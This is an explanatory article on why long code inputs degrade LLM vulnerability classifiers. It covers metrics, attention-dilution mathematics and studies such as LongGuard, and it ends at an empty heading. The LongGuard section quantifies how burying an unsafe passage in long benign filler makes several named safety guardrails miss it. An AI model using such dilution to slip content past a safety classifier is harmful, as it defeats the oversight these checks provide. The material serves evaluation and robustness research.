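# How long code inputs degrade large language model classifiers

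## How a language model classifies code, and how it can be wrong

A code classifier is a model that reads source code and assigns it a label from a fixed set. In security work the labels are usually "vulnerable" and "safe", or "malicious" and "benign" when the concern is sabotage in software that someone else wrote. Of the 227 studies reviewed in *A Systematic Literature Review on Detecting Software Vulnerabilities with Large Language Models* (Kaniewski, Schmidt and colleagues, 2025), 156 treated the task as a choice between two labels.

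A vulnerability is a mistake in a program that an attacker can exploit. The following C function, made up for illustration, copies a name out of a message received over a network. The first byte of the message gives the length of the name.

```c
int read_name(const uint8_t *msg, size_t msg_len, char out[256]) {
    size_t name_len = msg[0];
    memcpy(out, msg + 1, name_len);
    return (int)name_len;
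}
```

Nothing here compares the announced length with the real length of the message. An attacker can send ten bytes, the first of which has the value 200, and the function will copy 200 bytes, nearly all of them from whatever lies behind the message in memory. Programmers call this an out-of-bounds read. It can leak secrets or crash the program. The fix takes two lines:

```c
int read_name(const uint8_t *msg, size_t msg_len, char out[256]) {
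    if (msg_len < 1) return -1;
    size_t name_len = msg[0];
    if (name_len > msg_len - 1) return -1;
    memcpy(out, msg + 1, name_len);
    return (int)name_len;
}
```

The right label is "vulnerable" for the first version and "safe" for the second. Together, the two versions form a fix pair. Researchers build many benchmarks from such pairs by collecting recorded changes that repaired known vulnerabilities and labeling the code before each change vulnerable and the code after it safe. *PatchCon* (2026), a training method that uses these pairs, is based on the observation that the two versions differ only in small, security-critical edits. A classifier that judges code by its general appearance will therefore give both versions the same label.

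The labels are also unreliable, in part because a repair often arrives together with unrelated changes. *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model* (Cichoń and Dmitruk, 2026) cites an audit that found 20 to 71 percent of labels inaccurate in existing datasets. Some functions also have no correct label when considered in isolation. For example, the first version of `read_name` is harmless if every caller already checks the message, but the function's own code doesn't show whether they do.

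### From code to label

Chat models write text, so the most direct way to get a label is to ask for it. Cichoń and Dmitruk told each model to begin its answer with the exact line "Verdict: vulnerable" or "Verdict: not vulnerable" and then justify it. A short program extracted that line from each of three answers, and the majority verdict counted. Sovrano, Bauer and Bacchelli (2025), in *Large Language Models for In-File Vulnerability Localization*, asked for the explanation first, then the suspect line of code, then YES or NO.

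Either way, the model has to produce a verdict before it reaches its output limit. Cichoń and Dmitruk at one point capped the output at 1,024 tokens, the small units of text, often a few characters long, that a language model reads and writes. Under that cap, GPT-5.2 produced no verdict line in 19.3% of its answers; with a cap of 32,768 tokens, it always produced one. *Teaching LLMs Program Semantics via Symbolic Execution Traces* (Bayer, Zetzsche and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on whether C programs satisfy a given correctness property, and counted unreadable answers, timeouts and programs too long for the model as errors. That rule is defensible, but it doesn't distinguish a failure to answer from a wrong answer.

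A researcher can also get a classification without having the model write an answer. Before a language model emits a token, it computes a raw score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The researcher can ask whether a function contains a security vulnerability and read the scores for "yes" and "no" directly. The logit margin is the "yes" score minus the "no" score. Its sign gives the answer, and its size measures how far the answer was from flipping, which a one-word answer doesn't show. If only these two answers count, a margin *m* corresponds to a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−*m*)) for "yes", which is 50% at a margin of 0 and about 88% at a margin of 2.

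Both methods leave the model as it is. Fine-tuning, which means further training on labelled examples, changes it. For classification, researchers commonly replace the layer that scores the vocabulary with a small new one, a classification head. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Ensembling Large Language Models for Code Vulnerability Detection*, set out the arithmetic. The model turns the code *x* into a list of numbers *h*(*x*); the head multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds a constant *b*, and squeezes the sum into the range from 0 to 1:

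ŷ = σ(*W* · *h*(*x*) + *b*), where σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)).

Training adjusts the head and the model together until ŷ is near 1 for code labelled vulnerable and near 0 for the rest. A value above 0.5 then means "vulnerable", but the threshold can be set elsewhere. In *Mitigating fix reversal*, Bian, Li and colleagues (2026) used the threshold that gave the best result on validation data.

Fine-tuned classifiers are often small models such as CodeBERT, which is pre-trained on code and does not generate text. *From Vulnerabilities to Remediation* (Basic and Giaretta, 2026) uses the term "large language model" only for prompted systems that generate text, and puts CodeBERT in a separate class. Research on code length uses both kinds of model, and a finding about one may not hold for the other.

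Cichoń and Dmitruk tested written verdicts and yes/no scores on the same six open models. For each of 1,000 fix pairs, they checked whether the vulnerable version was rated more suspect than its repair. Random guessing would get 0.50 on this test. Written verdicts got between 0.50 and 0.57, depending on the model, and yes/no scores got between 0.45 and 0.55. Reading the scores directly did not reveal any skill beyond what the written answers showed.

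### What the model takes in

Sovrano and colleagues equate 128,000 tokens with about 500,000 characters, or roughly four characters per token. A model's context window is the maximum number of tokens it can take in at once, and software that feeds the model has to cut off anything beyond that. CodeBERT, for instance, gets only the first 510 tokens of a function. *Chasing Shadows* (Evertz, Risse and colleagues, 2025) found that about 49% of vulnerable functions exceed 512 tokens and 29% exceed 1,024. Bian and colleagues examined vulnerable functions longer than 4,000 tokens in the training data of PrimeVul, a benchmark of some 236,000 C and C++ functions. In 79% of them, the entire fix lay past CodeBERT's cut-off, so the model would receive none of the code that had to be changed.

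A function or a file rarely exceeds the context window of a current commercial model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* has a window of 1,050,000 tokens, of which at most 922,000 can be input, and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* has a window of a million. Anthropic estimates that 200,000 tokens is about 500 pages of text. If such a model does worse on a 2,000-token file than on a 200-token function, truncation cannot be the reason.

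Tokens inside the window influence one another through attention. The model keeps a list of numbers for each token, and in every layer it updates that list using a weighted average of the lists for that token and the ones before it. (CodeBERT and related models average over the tokens on both sides.) A formula sets the weights by comparing tokens with one another. The weights are never negative and add up to one, so giving more weight to one token leaves less for the others. To classify the first version of `read_name` correctly, the model must connect the line that sets `name_len` with the line that uses it, and detect that there is no check between them. This version has only four lines, so there are few other tokens to take weight away from the relevant ones.

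### How long code is, and how hard

Input sizes span five orders of magnitude. Bian and colleagues split PrimeVul's training functions by length into five roughly equal groups, with boundaries at 79, 160, 300 and 660 tokens. Whole files are about ten times as long as a typical function. In the web-application files that Sovrano and colleagues collected, the median file had eight or nine functions of around 1,000 characters each. Its total length was 6,300 to 8,700 characters (about 1,600 to 2,200 tokens), depending on the type of vulnerability.

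Packages, the bundles in which programmers share code, vary far more in size. In *Leveraging Code Slicing for LLMs-based Malicious NPM Package Detection*, Nguyen, Ho and colleagues (2025) measured packages from npm, the main registry for JavaScript. The median package had 3,594 tokens in 306 lines, but the mean was 162,920 tokens, and the largest package had 15.8 million, about seventeen times what GPT-6 Astra accepts. A repository, the full store of a project's code, has no typical size. At 2,000 tokens per file, 500 files fill a million-token window.

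Length here means the number of tokens. Complexity depends on how many branches and calls to other functions the code has, and how deeply its loops and conditions nest. Ten independent if-statements in a row allow 2¹⁰, or 1,024, different paths through a function that fits on half a page, while a thousand-line table of constants has one path. Even these counts miss some of the difficulty. Bayer and colleagues print a program of about a dozen lines that takes an arbitrary non-negative whole number and subtracts 2 until it reaches zero. If the starting number is odd, the program never stops. It reaches 1, and since the variable cannot hold a negative number, the next subtraction wraps around to the largest value the variable can hold, which is also odd, so the countdown repeats. Mistral Large 3, a model with 675 billion parameters, identified the wrap-around but still answered that the sequence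 must reach zero.

In real software, long code tends to be complex, so a drop in accuracy on longer functions may come from length or complexity. An experimenter can separate the two with a padding control, which adds comments or other inert text to lengthen the code without changing its behaviour.

### Counting the errors

Suppose a classifier goes through 1,000 functions, of which 50 are vulnerable, with these invented results:

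| | Flagged as vulnerable | Labelled safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly vulnerable | 30 (true positives) | 20 (false negatives) | 50 |
| Truly safe | 95 (false positives) | 855 (true negatives) | 950 |
| All | 125 | 875 | 1,000 |

Suppose a classifier checks 1,000 functions, 50 of which are vulnerable, and flags 125, of which 30 are vulnerable. The 20 vulnerable functions it misses are false negatives, and the 95 safe functions it flags are false positives. Recall is the share of vulnerable functions that it flags, 30 of 50, or 60%. Precision is the share of flagged functions that are vulnerable, 30 of 125, or 24%. The false positive rate is the share of safe functions that it flags, 95 of 950, or 10%. F1 combines precision *P* and recall *R* as 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*), which is high only when both are high; here it is 0.34. The flag rate is the share of all functions that it flags, whether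 or not they are vulnerable, which here is 12.5%.

Accuracy, the share of correct labels, is 88.5%. A classifier that always says "safe" would reach 95% on the same functions and find none of the 50 flaws. A 5% share of flawed functions is realistic. In their survey, Kaniewski and colleagues report that vulnerable functions make up 5.7% of the dataset DiverseVul, 5.1% of MegaVul and 2.9% of PrimeVul. Bayer and colleagues had a milder version of this problem. Always answering that the property holds would have scored 80% on their original collection, so they built a test set split evenly between the two answers.

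On balanced data, a classifier that flags everything has a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.5, which gives an F1 of 0.67 that looks respectable. Cichoń and Dmitruk compared 42 combinations of model and benchmark and found that F1 correlated strongly with how often a model flagged both versions of a pair (a rank correlation of 0.86) but only weakly with how often it got both right (0.16). The flag rate should therefore be reported with any F1, especially because some classifiers give almost every input the same label.

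Precision can be misleading when comparing code of different lengths, because it depends on how common vulnerable code is. In PrimeVul's training data, 0.27% of the functions in the shortest group are vulnerable, compared with 9.38% in the longest. If the classifier from the table had the same 60% recall and 10% false positive rate at every length, its precision would be under 2% on the shortest functions and about 38% on the longest, so it would seem to get better as functions got longer. Recall and the false positive rate avoid this problem because they don't depend on how common vulnerable code is.

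Studies also differ in what they count as a true positive. Sovrano and colleagues require the model to answer YES and copy at least one line that the fix changed. Their paper describes a YES with the wrong line as a false positive in one passage and as a false negative in the next. Under their stricter rule, the best accuracy any model achieved was 32.4%, on a set of files of which half were repaired versions. That figure is not comparable with plain yes/no scores from other studies.

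### Which way length pushes

Bayer and colleagues sorted their results by program length. On longer programs, most models still confirmed correct code about as reliably, so the false positive rate barely changed, but they caught fewer of the faulty programs, so recall fell sharply. Qwen3-32B, an open model, detected 90.0% of violations in programs of up to 25 lines and 32.1% in programs of 101 to 200 lines. The longer programs were different programs and may have been harder, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of length.

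Bian and colleagues did isolate the effect of length in a single case, where it caused a false alarm rather than a missed flaw. A function in the operating system SerenityOS that reads ZIP archives lacked several length checks, much like `read_name`, and a fine-tuned CodeBERT did not flag it. When the developers added the checks, the function grew longer and CodeBERT flagged the repaired version. The researchers then added wordless comments to the faulty version, matching the number of tokens the fix had added. This also pushed the score over the alarm threshold, although the comments did not change what the code did.

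Added length can push a classifier toward "safe" or toward "vulnerable". Bayer and colleagues prompted chat models, while Bian and colleagues fine-tuned a small model on data in which long functions are more often vulnerable. How to handle a long input depends on whether that difference explains the opposite results or whether both effects act on the same classifier at once.

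## How attention to the decisive lines thins out

A classifier may miss a flaw well inside its context window because of attention dilution, in which the tokens that decide the answer receive less attention as other tokens are added to the input. Part of this effect follows from the arithmetic of standard attention, so it occurs in any model that uses it. Whether dilution changes verdicts has to be measured, and the best measurements so far come from classifiers that read text rather than code.

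### One token among many

Attention weights come from many parallel units called heads. Each head gives every token it can read a score *s*, and a function called softmax turns the *n* scores into weights:

*α*ᵢ = e^(*s*ᵢ) / (e^(*s*₁) + e^(*s*₂) + … + e^(*s*ₙ)).

The head's output is the sum *α*₁*v*₁ + … + *α*ₙ*v*ₙ, where *v*ᵢ, the value of token *i*, is the list of numbers that this token contributes. Every exponential is positive, so each new token, however irrelevant, enlarges the denominator and lowers every existing weight, as Vasylenko, Pitorro and colleagues point out in *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025).

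To get a sense of the size of the effect, suppose that one decisive token has the score *s* + *d* and the other *n* − 1 tokens all have the score *s*. The decisive token's weight is

e^(*s*+*d*) / (e^(*s*+*d*) + (*n* − 1)e^*s*) = e^*d* / (e^*d* + *n* − 1).

With a lead of *d* = 6, the decisive token gets e⁶ ≈ 403 times the weight of any single rival. That ratio stays the same at every length, but longer inputs have more rivals. For the decisive token to keep half the total weight, e^*d* must equal *n* − 1, so *d* has to grow as ln *n*, or by about 2.3 for every tenfold increase in length.

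| Tokens in the input | Weight of the decisive token at *d* = 6 | Lead *d* needed for a weight of one half |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.45 | 6.2 |
| 5,000 | 0.07 | 8.5 |
| 50,000 | 0.008 | 10.8 |

A lead of 6 is a fair guess for code, though perhaps too high. In *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2025) ran a source file of about 4,000 tokens through two small Google models, Gemma 2B and Gemma 7B, and recorded the gap between the highest and lowest scores in every attention head. The gap averaged 5.69 in the smaller model and 5.82 in the larger. Because it is measured from the lowest score, the top token's lead over ordinary tokens must usually be smaller. Some heads had much wider gaps, up to 14.78 in Gemma 2B and 32.74 in Gemma 7B. A lead of 14.78 over all other tokens would keep 98% of the weight on the decisive token even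 at 50,000 tokens.

The same paper contains a lemma that covers unequal scores. It assumes that all scores stay between two fixed limits, *m* and *M*, however long the input becomes, and that the temperature *θ*, a constant by which softmax may divide the scores, is above zero. Writing *δ* for *M* − *m*, every weight then satisfies

e^(−*δ*/*θ*) / *n* ≤ *α*ᵢ ≤ e^(*δ*/*θ*) / *n*.

Both limits shrink in proportion to 1/*n*, so every attention weight eventually does too. Another theorem proves that the scores stay within fixed limits in models that build their input from a finite vocabulary, use continuous functions in every layer and attend to the whole input.

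The upper limit can be uninformative until the input is very long. At *δ* = 6 and *θ* = 1, it is 403/*n*, which rules nothing out until the input exceeds 403 tokens. For the widest gap in Gemma 7B, it rules nothing out below 10¹⁴ tokens. The assumption of fixed limits also fits some ranges of length poorly. Vasylenko and colleagues note that if scores behave like independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation *σ*, the expected gap between the highest and the lowest grows roughly as 2*σ*√(2 ln *n*). This is slower than the ln *n* growth needed to keep a token's share of attention constant, and the highest-scoring token in a longer random draw need not be the decisive one.

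Veličković and colleagues trained a small model with a single attention head to find the largest item in a set and report which of ten classes it belonged to. The training sets had at most 16 items. Accuracy was 98.6% on sets of 16, 81.3% on sets of 256, 53.8% on sets of 1,024 and 12.4% on sets of 16,384, where guessing would get 10%. They also proved that such a model must fail at some length on an input with one decisive item among copies of another item. Once the decisive item's attention weight is so small that the computer rounds it to zero, the model gives the same answer with or without that item, so it must be wrong in one of the two cases. A long fix pair poses a similar problem because its two versions differ in only a few tokens.

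### Why thin attention may leave the answer unchanged

A small attention weight does not necessarily mean a small influence. In *Exposing Attention Glitches with Flip-Flop Language Modeling*, Liu, Ash and colleagues (2023) studied an artificial language in which each instruction (write, ignore or read) comes with a 0 or a 1. After a "read", the model must repeat the digit that came with the latest "write" and disregard everything in between, so the task has one decisive token among irrelevant ones. They prove that softmax weights spread out as the string grows, but note that this need not affect the layer's output.

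The reason is that a token's contribution depends on its value as well as its weight. If the model has learned to give every "ignore" token a value of zero in the directions that matter, those tokens take weight but add nothing to the sum. In the worked example above, the head would output 0.45*v* at 500 tokens and 0.008*v* at 50,000, where *v* is the value of the decisive token. Both outputs are lists of numbers with the same proportions, but the second is about 56 times smaller. Most models include a step called layer normalization, which rescales such lists to a standard size and would make the two outputs identical.

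Liu and colleagues add the condition that the number of contributing tokens must stay limited as the input grows, which code seldom meets. A model could plausibly learn to give blank lines and comments a value near zero, but a long file also contains other copies, lengths and checks, and a classifier that ignored all of these could not find the flaw in `read_name` either. A second difficulty is that in the standard design, which Vasylenko and colleagues write out, the layer adds the head's output to the numbers the token already carries before normalization. A contribution 56 times smaller therefore does count for less, unless later layers amplify it.

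The experiments with the artificial language fit neither extreme. Transformers (the usual design for language models) trained on strings with 80% "ignore" instructions made sporadic errors on strings with 98%, but answered most of them correctly, which one would not expect from the attention weights alone. They also made errors on strings with only 10% "ignore" instructions, where filler can hardly be the cause. Liu and colleagues suggest that the many "write" tokens in such strings may dilute one another. In some trained models, the highest weight fell on a wrong token even though the answer was right. When Liu and colleagues multiplied each weight by the size of the token's value vector, the correct token had the highest result.

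The formula shows that attention thins out, but not whether this causes a classifier with dozens of layers to give wrong verdicts. Finding out requires measuring both attention and verdicts on the same inputs.

### A test on classifiers of harmful text

*LongGuard* (Chen, Wu and Hu, 2026) reports such measurements for guardrails, which are models that label a message to a chatbot, or the chatbot's reply, as safe or unsafe. The paper tests 13 models, two of them in both a strict and a loose setting, for a total of 15 guardrails. Developers train and test guardrails almost entirely on short texts.

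The researchers took short passages with known labels from 17 public benchmarks and placed each one inside English Wikipedia text, at the start, at the end or at one of three points between. The inputs had eight total lengths, doubling from 256 to 32,768 words. To keep the filler harmless, the researchers ran all the Wikipedia text through a set of guardrails and discarded any piece that at least one guardrail flagged. This gave 30,400 inputs, 17,600 of them with an unsafe passage. The correct label for each input is the label of its passage.

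Recall on unsafe inputs fell by an average of 50 percentage points from the shortest inputs to the longest. Safe recall, the share of safe inputs that a guardrail labels safe, barely changed. The figures for the 15 guardrails show an average rise of 1.3 points, although the paper's text reports it as a fall. The table shows results for five of the guardrails, in percent.

| Guardrail | Unsafe recall, 256 words | Unsafe recall, 4,096 words | Unsafe recall, 32,768 words | Safe recall, 256 words | Safe recall, 32,768 words |
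|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-SafeGuard-20B | 83.7 | 81.3 | 68.9 | 81.1 | 79.9 |
| PolyGuard-7B | 91.9 | 87.0 | 50.3 | 67.2 | 77.8 |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B (strict) | 87.9 | 80.0 | 33.5 | 84.8 | 95.3 |
| LlamaGuard3-8B | 66.1 | 25.9 | 14.5 | 92.1 | 98.3 |
| NemotronGuardV3-8B | 78.1 | 36.9 | 16.9 | 86.3 | 54.1 |

The average for safe recall combines increases in 11 of the 15 guardrails, of up to 16.7 points, with decreases in the other four. The 11 were therefore drifting toward "safe" on every kind of input, and one of them ended with an unsafe recall of zero. The other four gave unreadable answers to between 6.5% and 39.7% of the longest inputs. Unreadable answers are scored as wrong whichever label is correct, so part of these four models' loss on unsafe inputs must come from failing to answer in the required form.

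Longer inputs in this design are also more diluted, so the researchers used a second set of 8,800 inputs to separate the two effects. They filled these inputs entirely with copies of the unsafe passage, which kept the share of unsafe text at 100% at every length. Average recall fell from 85.4% at 256 words to 67.5% at 32,768, compared with a fall from 76.0% to 25.1% with Wikipedia filler. Length without dilution thus lowered recall by about 18 points, and length with dilution by about 51. If the two effects simply add up, dilution accounts for some 33 points. They may not, because hundreds of copies give a model hundreds of chances to detect the passage and also make the text very strange.

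Recall on the Wikipedia inputs was also lower when the unsafe passage made up a smaller share of the words. For messages to a chatbot, recall was 73.7% when the passage made up at least 50% of the words and 31.7% when it made up less than 0.5%. For chatbot replies, the corresponding figures were 83.5% and 33.6%.

The formula does not predict two other results. It has no term for position, yet in messages to a chatbot, passages at either end did better than passages in the middle, by 6.7 points at 256 words and by 30.9 points at 16,384. So either the lead *d* depends on a passage's position, or the layers that process the passage's value treat positions differently. Recall was also 1.7 to 4.5 points higher when the filler was related articles rather than random ones, even though related text should compete harder for attention. Chen and colleagues suspect that related text keeps the subject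 of risk active in the model. If so, the filler's values also contribute to the verdict, and here they happen to push it toward the correct answer.

### From attention to the verdict

Chen and colleagues measured attention in six of the guardrails at the last token of the input, where the model computes its scores for "safe" and "unsafe". They averaged over all heads and layers to find how much of that token's attention went to the unsafe passage, the Wikipedia text and the fixed wording of the prompt. As the input grew from 256 to 32,768 words, attention to the unsafe passage fell to between a third and a fifth of its starting value, depending on the model, and attention to the Wikipedia text rose by the same amount. When copies of the passage filled the input instead, attention to unsafe text rose with length.

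The passage's share of attention fell only three- to fivefold as the input grew 128-fold, probably because a few heads gave the passage a large lead. If all heads had given it only a small lead, its share would have fallen nearly in proportion to length. In each guardrail, the 5% of heads that attended most to the passage accounted for 28 to 52% of all attention to it at 256 words, and for 34 to 51% at 32,768 words. Mostly the same heads stand out in the general-purpose models that the guardrails were built from (the rank correlation is at least 0.74 for every pair), but at the longest length their share was 8 to 20 percentage points higher in the guardrails. Fine-tuning on safety labels seems to have strengthened existing heads rather than created new ones.

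The logit margin, which is the "unsafe" logit minus the "safe" logit, fell along with attention. On unsafe inputs, it was lower at 32,768 words than at 256 in all six models, and in several of them much of the distribution fell below zero, where the answer changes to "safe". In the control with repeated passages, the margin did not fall systematically, so a shrinking margin in these six models does not explain that control's 18-point loss. Chen and colleagues mention context-window limits and positions beyond those seen in training as possible causes.

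Attention, margin and recall all decline with length, so they are bound to correlate somewhat. To allow for this, the researchers computed partial correlations. They removed from each quantity the part that a straight-line fit to the logarithm of length predicts, then correlated what was left. They had 48 data points, one for each combination of six models and eight lengths.

| | Plain correlation | After allowing for length |
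|---|---|---|
| Attention to the passage and logit margin | 0.76 | 0.65 |
| Logit margin and recall | 0.88 | 0.83 |
| Attention to the passage and recall | 0.73 | 0.56 |

These figures are weaker evidence than they look. Margin and recall are linked almost by definition, since a model flags an input when the margin is positive. After controlling for length, much of the remaining variation is between models. A guardrail that attends closely to unsafe passages and also has high recall at every length would produce a positive correlation, even if changes in its attention had no effect on its answers. Chen and colleagues describe the result as consistent with a causal chain, not proof of one.

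The researchers' masking experiments give more direct evidence of a cause. The six guardrails flagged 47.8% of unsafe inputs that were 8,192 words or longer. When the researchers masked everything except the unsafe passage and the fixed wording of the prompt, the figure rose to 70.2%. When they left an equal amount of Wikipedia text visible instead of the unsafe passage, it dropped to 24.0%. Shortening the input is therefore not enough, and the unsafe passage has to be in the part that is kept. The 24.0% is a little puzzling, since guardrails had already classified all of that Wikipedia text as harmless. Some of the flags in the other two conditions may likewise have had little to do with the unsafe passage.

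The other intervention changed only attention. In the 5% of heads that most consistently attended more to the passage than to the filler, the researchers multiplied the last token's attention to the passage by 2, 4 or 8, then rescaled the weights to sum to one. Recall rose by 1.5, 3.8 and 6.4 points. The same change in an equal number of randomly chosen heads lowered recall by 0.1 to 0.3 points. So attention to the passage influences the verdict. But multiplying it by 8 in the heads that matter most recovered only 6.4 points, while removing the filler recovered 22. The filler must lower recall mostly in other ways, perhaps through the remaining heads or through the many steps in which tokens exchange information before the last token attends to them.

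### What carries over to code

LongGuard used Wikipedia text as filler in its main experiment and in all of its measurements of attention. In a smaller test that used source code as filler for 800 of the passages, the six guardrails' average unsafe recall fell from 83.7% at 256 words to 49.0% at 32,768 words. It fell further when the filler was ordinary chatbot conversations, from 68.7% to 27.3%. Long stretches of code can therefore cause a text classifier to miss a harmful passage of prose, but no version of the experiment tested whether classifiers miss a flaw in a program.

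A vulnerable line looks more like its neighbors than a threatening message, with its different subject and tone, looks like the encyclopedia article around it. This should give the vulnerable line a smaller lead *d* and make dilution worse. Many flaws, such as the missing check in `read_name`, also have no single decisive passage. But code often repeats the information that a classifier needs, such as variable names and types, and a longer function can supply context that a short one lacks. *SoK* (2025), a review of security problems in AI tools for code, reports that F1 for vulnerability detection rose with function length in C, C++ and Java. F1 depends on how common vulnerable code is in each length group, so the rise does not show that recall improved. The result is still a reason not to apply LongGuard's 50 points to source code.

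No published study appears to have tracked the attention that a flawed line receives as the code around it grows. *Representation Matters* (2026) names "context dilution" as a cause of errors in reasoning about vulnerabilities, but infers it from accuracy figures and a case study. Some causal evidence comes from a related task, predicting a program's output. In *Post-hoc Attention Steering of Large Language Models for Robust Code Understanding*, Rong, Yadavally and Nguyen (2026) inserted code with no effect into short programs, which cut Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on one benchmark from 83.1% to 66.1%. Increasing attention to the statements that determine the output raised it to 77.2%.

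Al Atiiq, Zhou and Gehrmann (2026) made the closest measurement on vulnerable code in *Dissecting the Black Box*. They gave Gemma-2-2b, a two-billion-parameter model, 236 vulnerable and 236 safe functions from PrimeVul and compared how its heads distributed attention in the functions it classified correctly. The five heads whose attention differed most between the two groups all focused on a few tokens in safe functions and spread their attention more widely in vulnerable ones. Al Atiiq and colleagues conclude that these heads detect signs of safety, such as boundary checks, and that the model answers "vulnerable" when it finds none.

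Function length could also explain the difference in attention between vulnerable and safe functions. Vulnerable functions in PrimeVul tend to be longer, and Al Atiiq and colleagues describe no step that matches the two groups by length. They measured concentration by the largest attention weight and by entropy, which is zero when all attention falls on one token and reaches its maximum, ln *n*, when attention is spread evenly over *n* tokens. In a longer function, softmax tends to lower the largest weight and raise the entropy whether or not the function is safe. Repeating the comparison on functions of equal length would show how much of the difference remains.

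Entropy is also an uncertain guide to whether a model can still find the information it needs. In *Explaining Length Extrapolation Across Attention Architectures*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained small models on texts of up to about 8,000 tokens and had them retrieve facts from longer ones. With standard attention, entropy rose steeply as retrieval failed, as the dilution account predicts. Native Sparse Attention, which lets each token attend only to selected blocks of text, also failed, but its entropy stayed nearly constant. Its accuracy on the simplest retrieval task fell from 89% at 8,000 tokens to 25% at 32,000 because it increasingly selected the wrong blocks. *Cracks in the Foundation* (2026), a comparison of model designs, even reports that higher entropy went with better performance on long inputs.

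If Al Atiiq and colleagues are right about the heads that detect safety, dilution in code need not push a classifier toward "safe" as it did in the guardrails. In LongGuard, the decisive tokens were evidence of harm, and losing them left a harmless-looking text. In the repaired `read_name`, the decisive tokens are the two added checks, so a classifier that gives them too little weight will treat the copy as unprotected and wrongly flag the function as vulnerable. However, their own interventions complicate this prediction. When they replaced the activity of one middle layer with its average, the model still correctly classified 65% of the safe functions it had previously got right, but only 6% of the vulnerable ones. This suggests that it falls back on "safe" when it loses information of any kind.

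## Irrelevant code, sheer length and complexity as separate causes

Adding code to a program does more than dilute the model's attention. A 2,000-token file is longer than a 200-token function, and it usually also contains more code unrelated to the flaw and takes more reasoning to follow. These causes call for different remedies. If irrelevant code is the cause, removing it should help, and adding blank lines should do no harm. If length itself is the cause, adding blank lines should hurt too. If the reasoning is hard, the program will still be hard after all the irrelevant code is removed.

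Most experiments that separate these causes don't use classification. Several use output prediction, in which a model receives a short function and an input and must state what the function returns. The correct answer is always known, and researchers can surround the function with any text they choose.

### Unrelated functions around the target

In *Trace Gadgets*, a paper mainly about slicing, Mächtle, Loose and colleagues (2025) tested seven models on the same 100 targets from CRUXEval, a benchmark of output-prediction tasks. They added increasing numbers of other CRUXEval functions in random order, using the same additions for every model. None of these functions interacted with the target, so the correct answer never changed.

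The two commercial models, Claude 3.7 and GPT-4o, kept almost all of their accuracy. Phi-4, a small open model, started with the highest accuracy of the seven, over 70%, and fell to around 10%. The typical loss was around ten points. The inputs exceeded the context windows of CodeLlama (16,000 tokens) and Mixtral (32,000), so neither could complete the series. Mächtle and colleagues conclude that smaller models degrade more. Their curves fit this conclusion, although the seven models also differ in training.

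Phi-4 may have failed to find the target among the other functions, or found it but failed to work through it. Štorek, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Sense and Sensitivity*, tested these two abilities separately. They placed CRUXEval functions among 20 to 80 unrelated Python functions, for a total of about 4,000 to 16,000 tokens, and asked models either to copy the target word for word or to predict its output. The six larger models copied it correctly more than 95% of the time, regardless of its position. Their output predictions got much worse when the target was deep inside the input, with the median model losing 53% of the accuracy it had at its best position. The models could apparently find the code but had trouble working through it. The comparison is slightly uneven because every line in the copying test carried a unique key that made it easier to locate.

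CRUXEval may understate the loss, because models can often guess what a familiar-looking function does. When Štorek and colleagues deleted half the lines of each function, output-prediction accuracy fell by only 60%, whereas a Python interpreter lost 76 percentage points after a single deletion. They therefore built a task that models can't solve by guessing, in which a function fills a list by adding a different arbitrary number to the input for each entry, with the lines in scrambled order. Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B solved 85% of these tasks when it saw the function alone. When the function was placed among 80 unrelated ones, accuracy was 53 points, or 91%, lower at the worst position than at the best, which implies about 5% and 58% respectively. GPT-4.1 stayed near-perfect with two-digit numbers but lost up to 43% of its accuracy with six-digit ones.

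A fix pair is more like the second task than the first, because guessing from what looks familiar gives the same answer for both versions.

Such losses do not appear in every test. *Robustness and Reasoning Fidelity of Large Language Models* (2026) tested models on multiple-choice questions about Java and COBOL code, with one irrelevant snippet planted in 32,000 to 128,000 tokens of context. Most of the open models stayed fairly stable, and Qwen3-30B-thinking scored between 71% and 79% on COBOL across these context lengths. But one snippet adds little to a context full of other code, so this experiment is a weak test of the effect of the amount of irrelevant code.

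### A classifier drawn to the wrong routine

*Representation Matters* tested classification directly by asking one model, Qwen3.6-Plus, whether each of 107 C and C++ functions from PrimeVul contained a named type of flaw. Of these functions, 55 were vulnerable and 52 were safe. Only the presentation varied: some prompts contained source code, some contained a text version of one or more program graphs, and some contained both. Program graphs record the syntax of each statement, the order in which statements can run, or which statements depend on which. The graph text quotes fragments of the code, but sorts them by line and adds the links.

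| Prompt | Average input tokens | Prompts cut to fit the size limit | Accuracy on readable answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source only | 10,767 | 43.9% | 53.5% |
| Graphs only | 5,973 | 10.7% | 74.4% |
| Source and graphs | 12,938 | 59.9% | 69.4% |

Accuracy was five points lower with source and graphs together than with graphs alone, even though the combination contains more information. Truncation could explain part of the drop, since the researchers capped prompts at 50,000 characters and had to shorten most of the combined ones, but one case shows that it can't explain all of it.

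The function, from the remote-desktop program FreeRDP, reads a number of "pipes" from a message and allocates memory for them. Before allocating, it checks that the message is long enough to describe that many, so the correct label is "safe". The model gave that label for all six graph-only prompts, but labelled the function "vulnerable" for all three prompts that added source code. These prompts had between 17,853 and 26,008 characters, so nothing had to be cut. But the added source included other parts of the file, including a separate routine that computes a buffer size as 16 + `NumberOfPipes` * 20, and the model mistook this calculation for the flaw. Here irrelevant code caused a false positive because it contained a plausible flaw that shared a variable name with the target, which essays or blank lines could not have done.

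The case is more convincing than the averages, partly because the graph-only group includes combinations of graphs that were not tested with source code added. Where a direct comparison is possible, the gap is smaller. Syntax graphs scored 72.1% alone and 69.3% with source code, and dependence graphs scored 69.0% alone and 65.7% with it. Each condition was run once and had about 100 answers, so these gaps amount to roughly three functions. When a prompt exceeded the size limit, the researchers also removed its worked examples first, so the longest prompts tended to have the fewest. On the 23 functions tested for double frees (releasing the same memory twice), accuracy was higher with source code, 76.2% against 64.6%, so code that distracts from one kind of flaw may be needed to recognise another.

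### Length with the distraction removed

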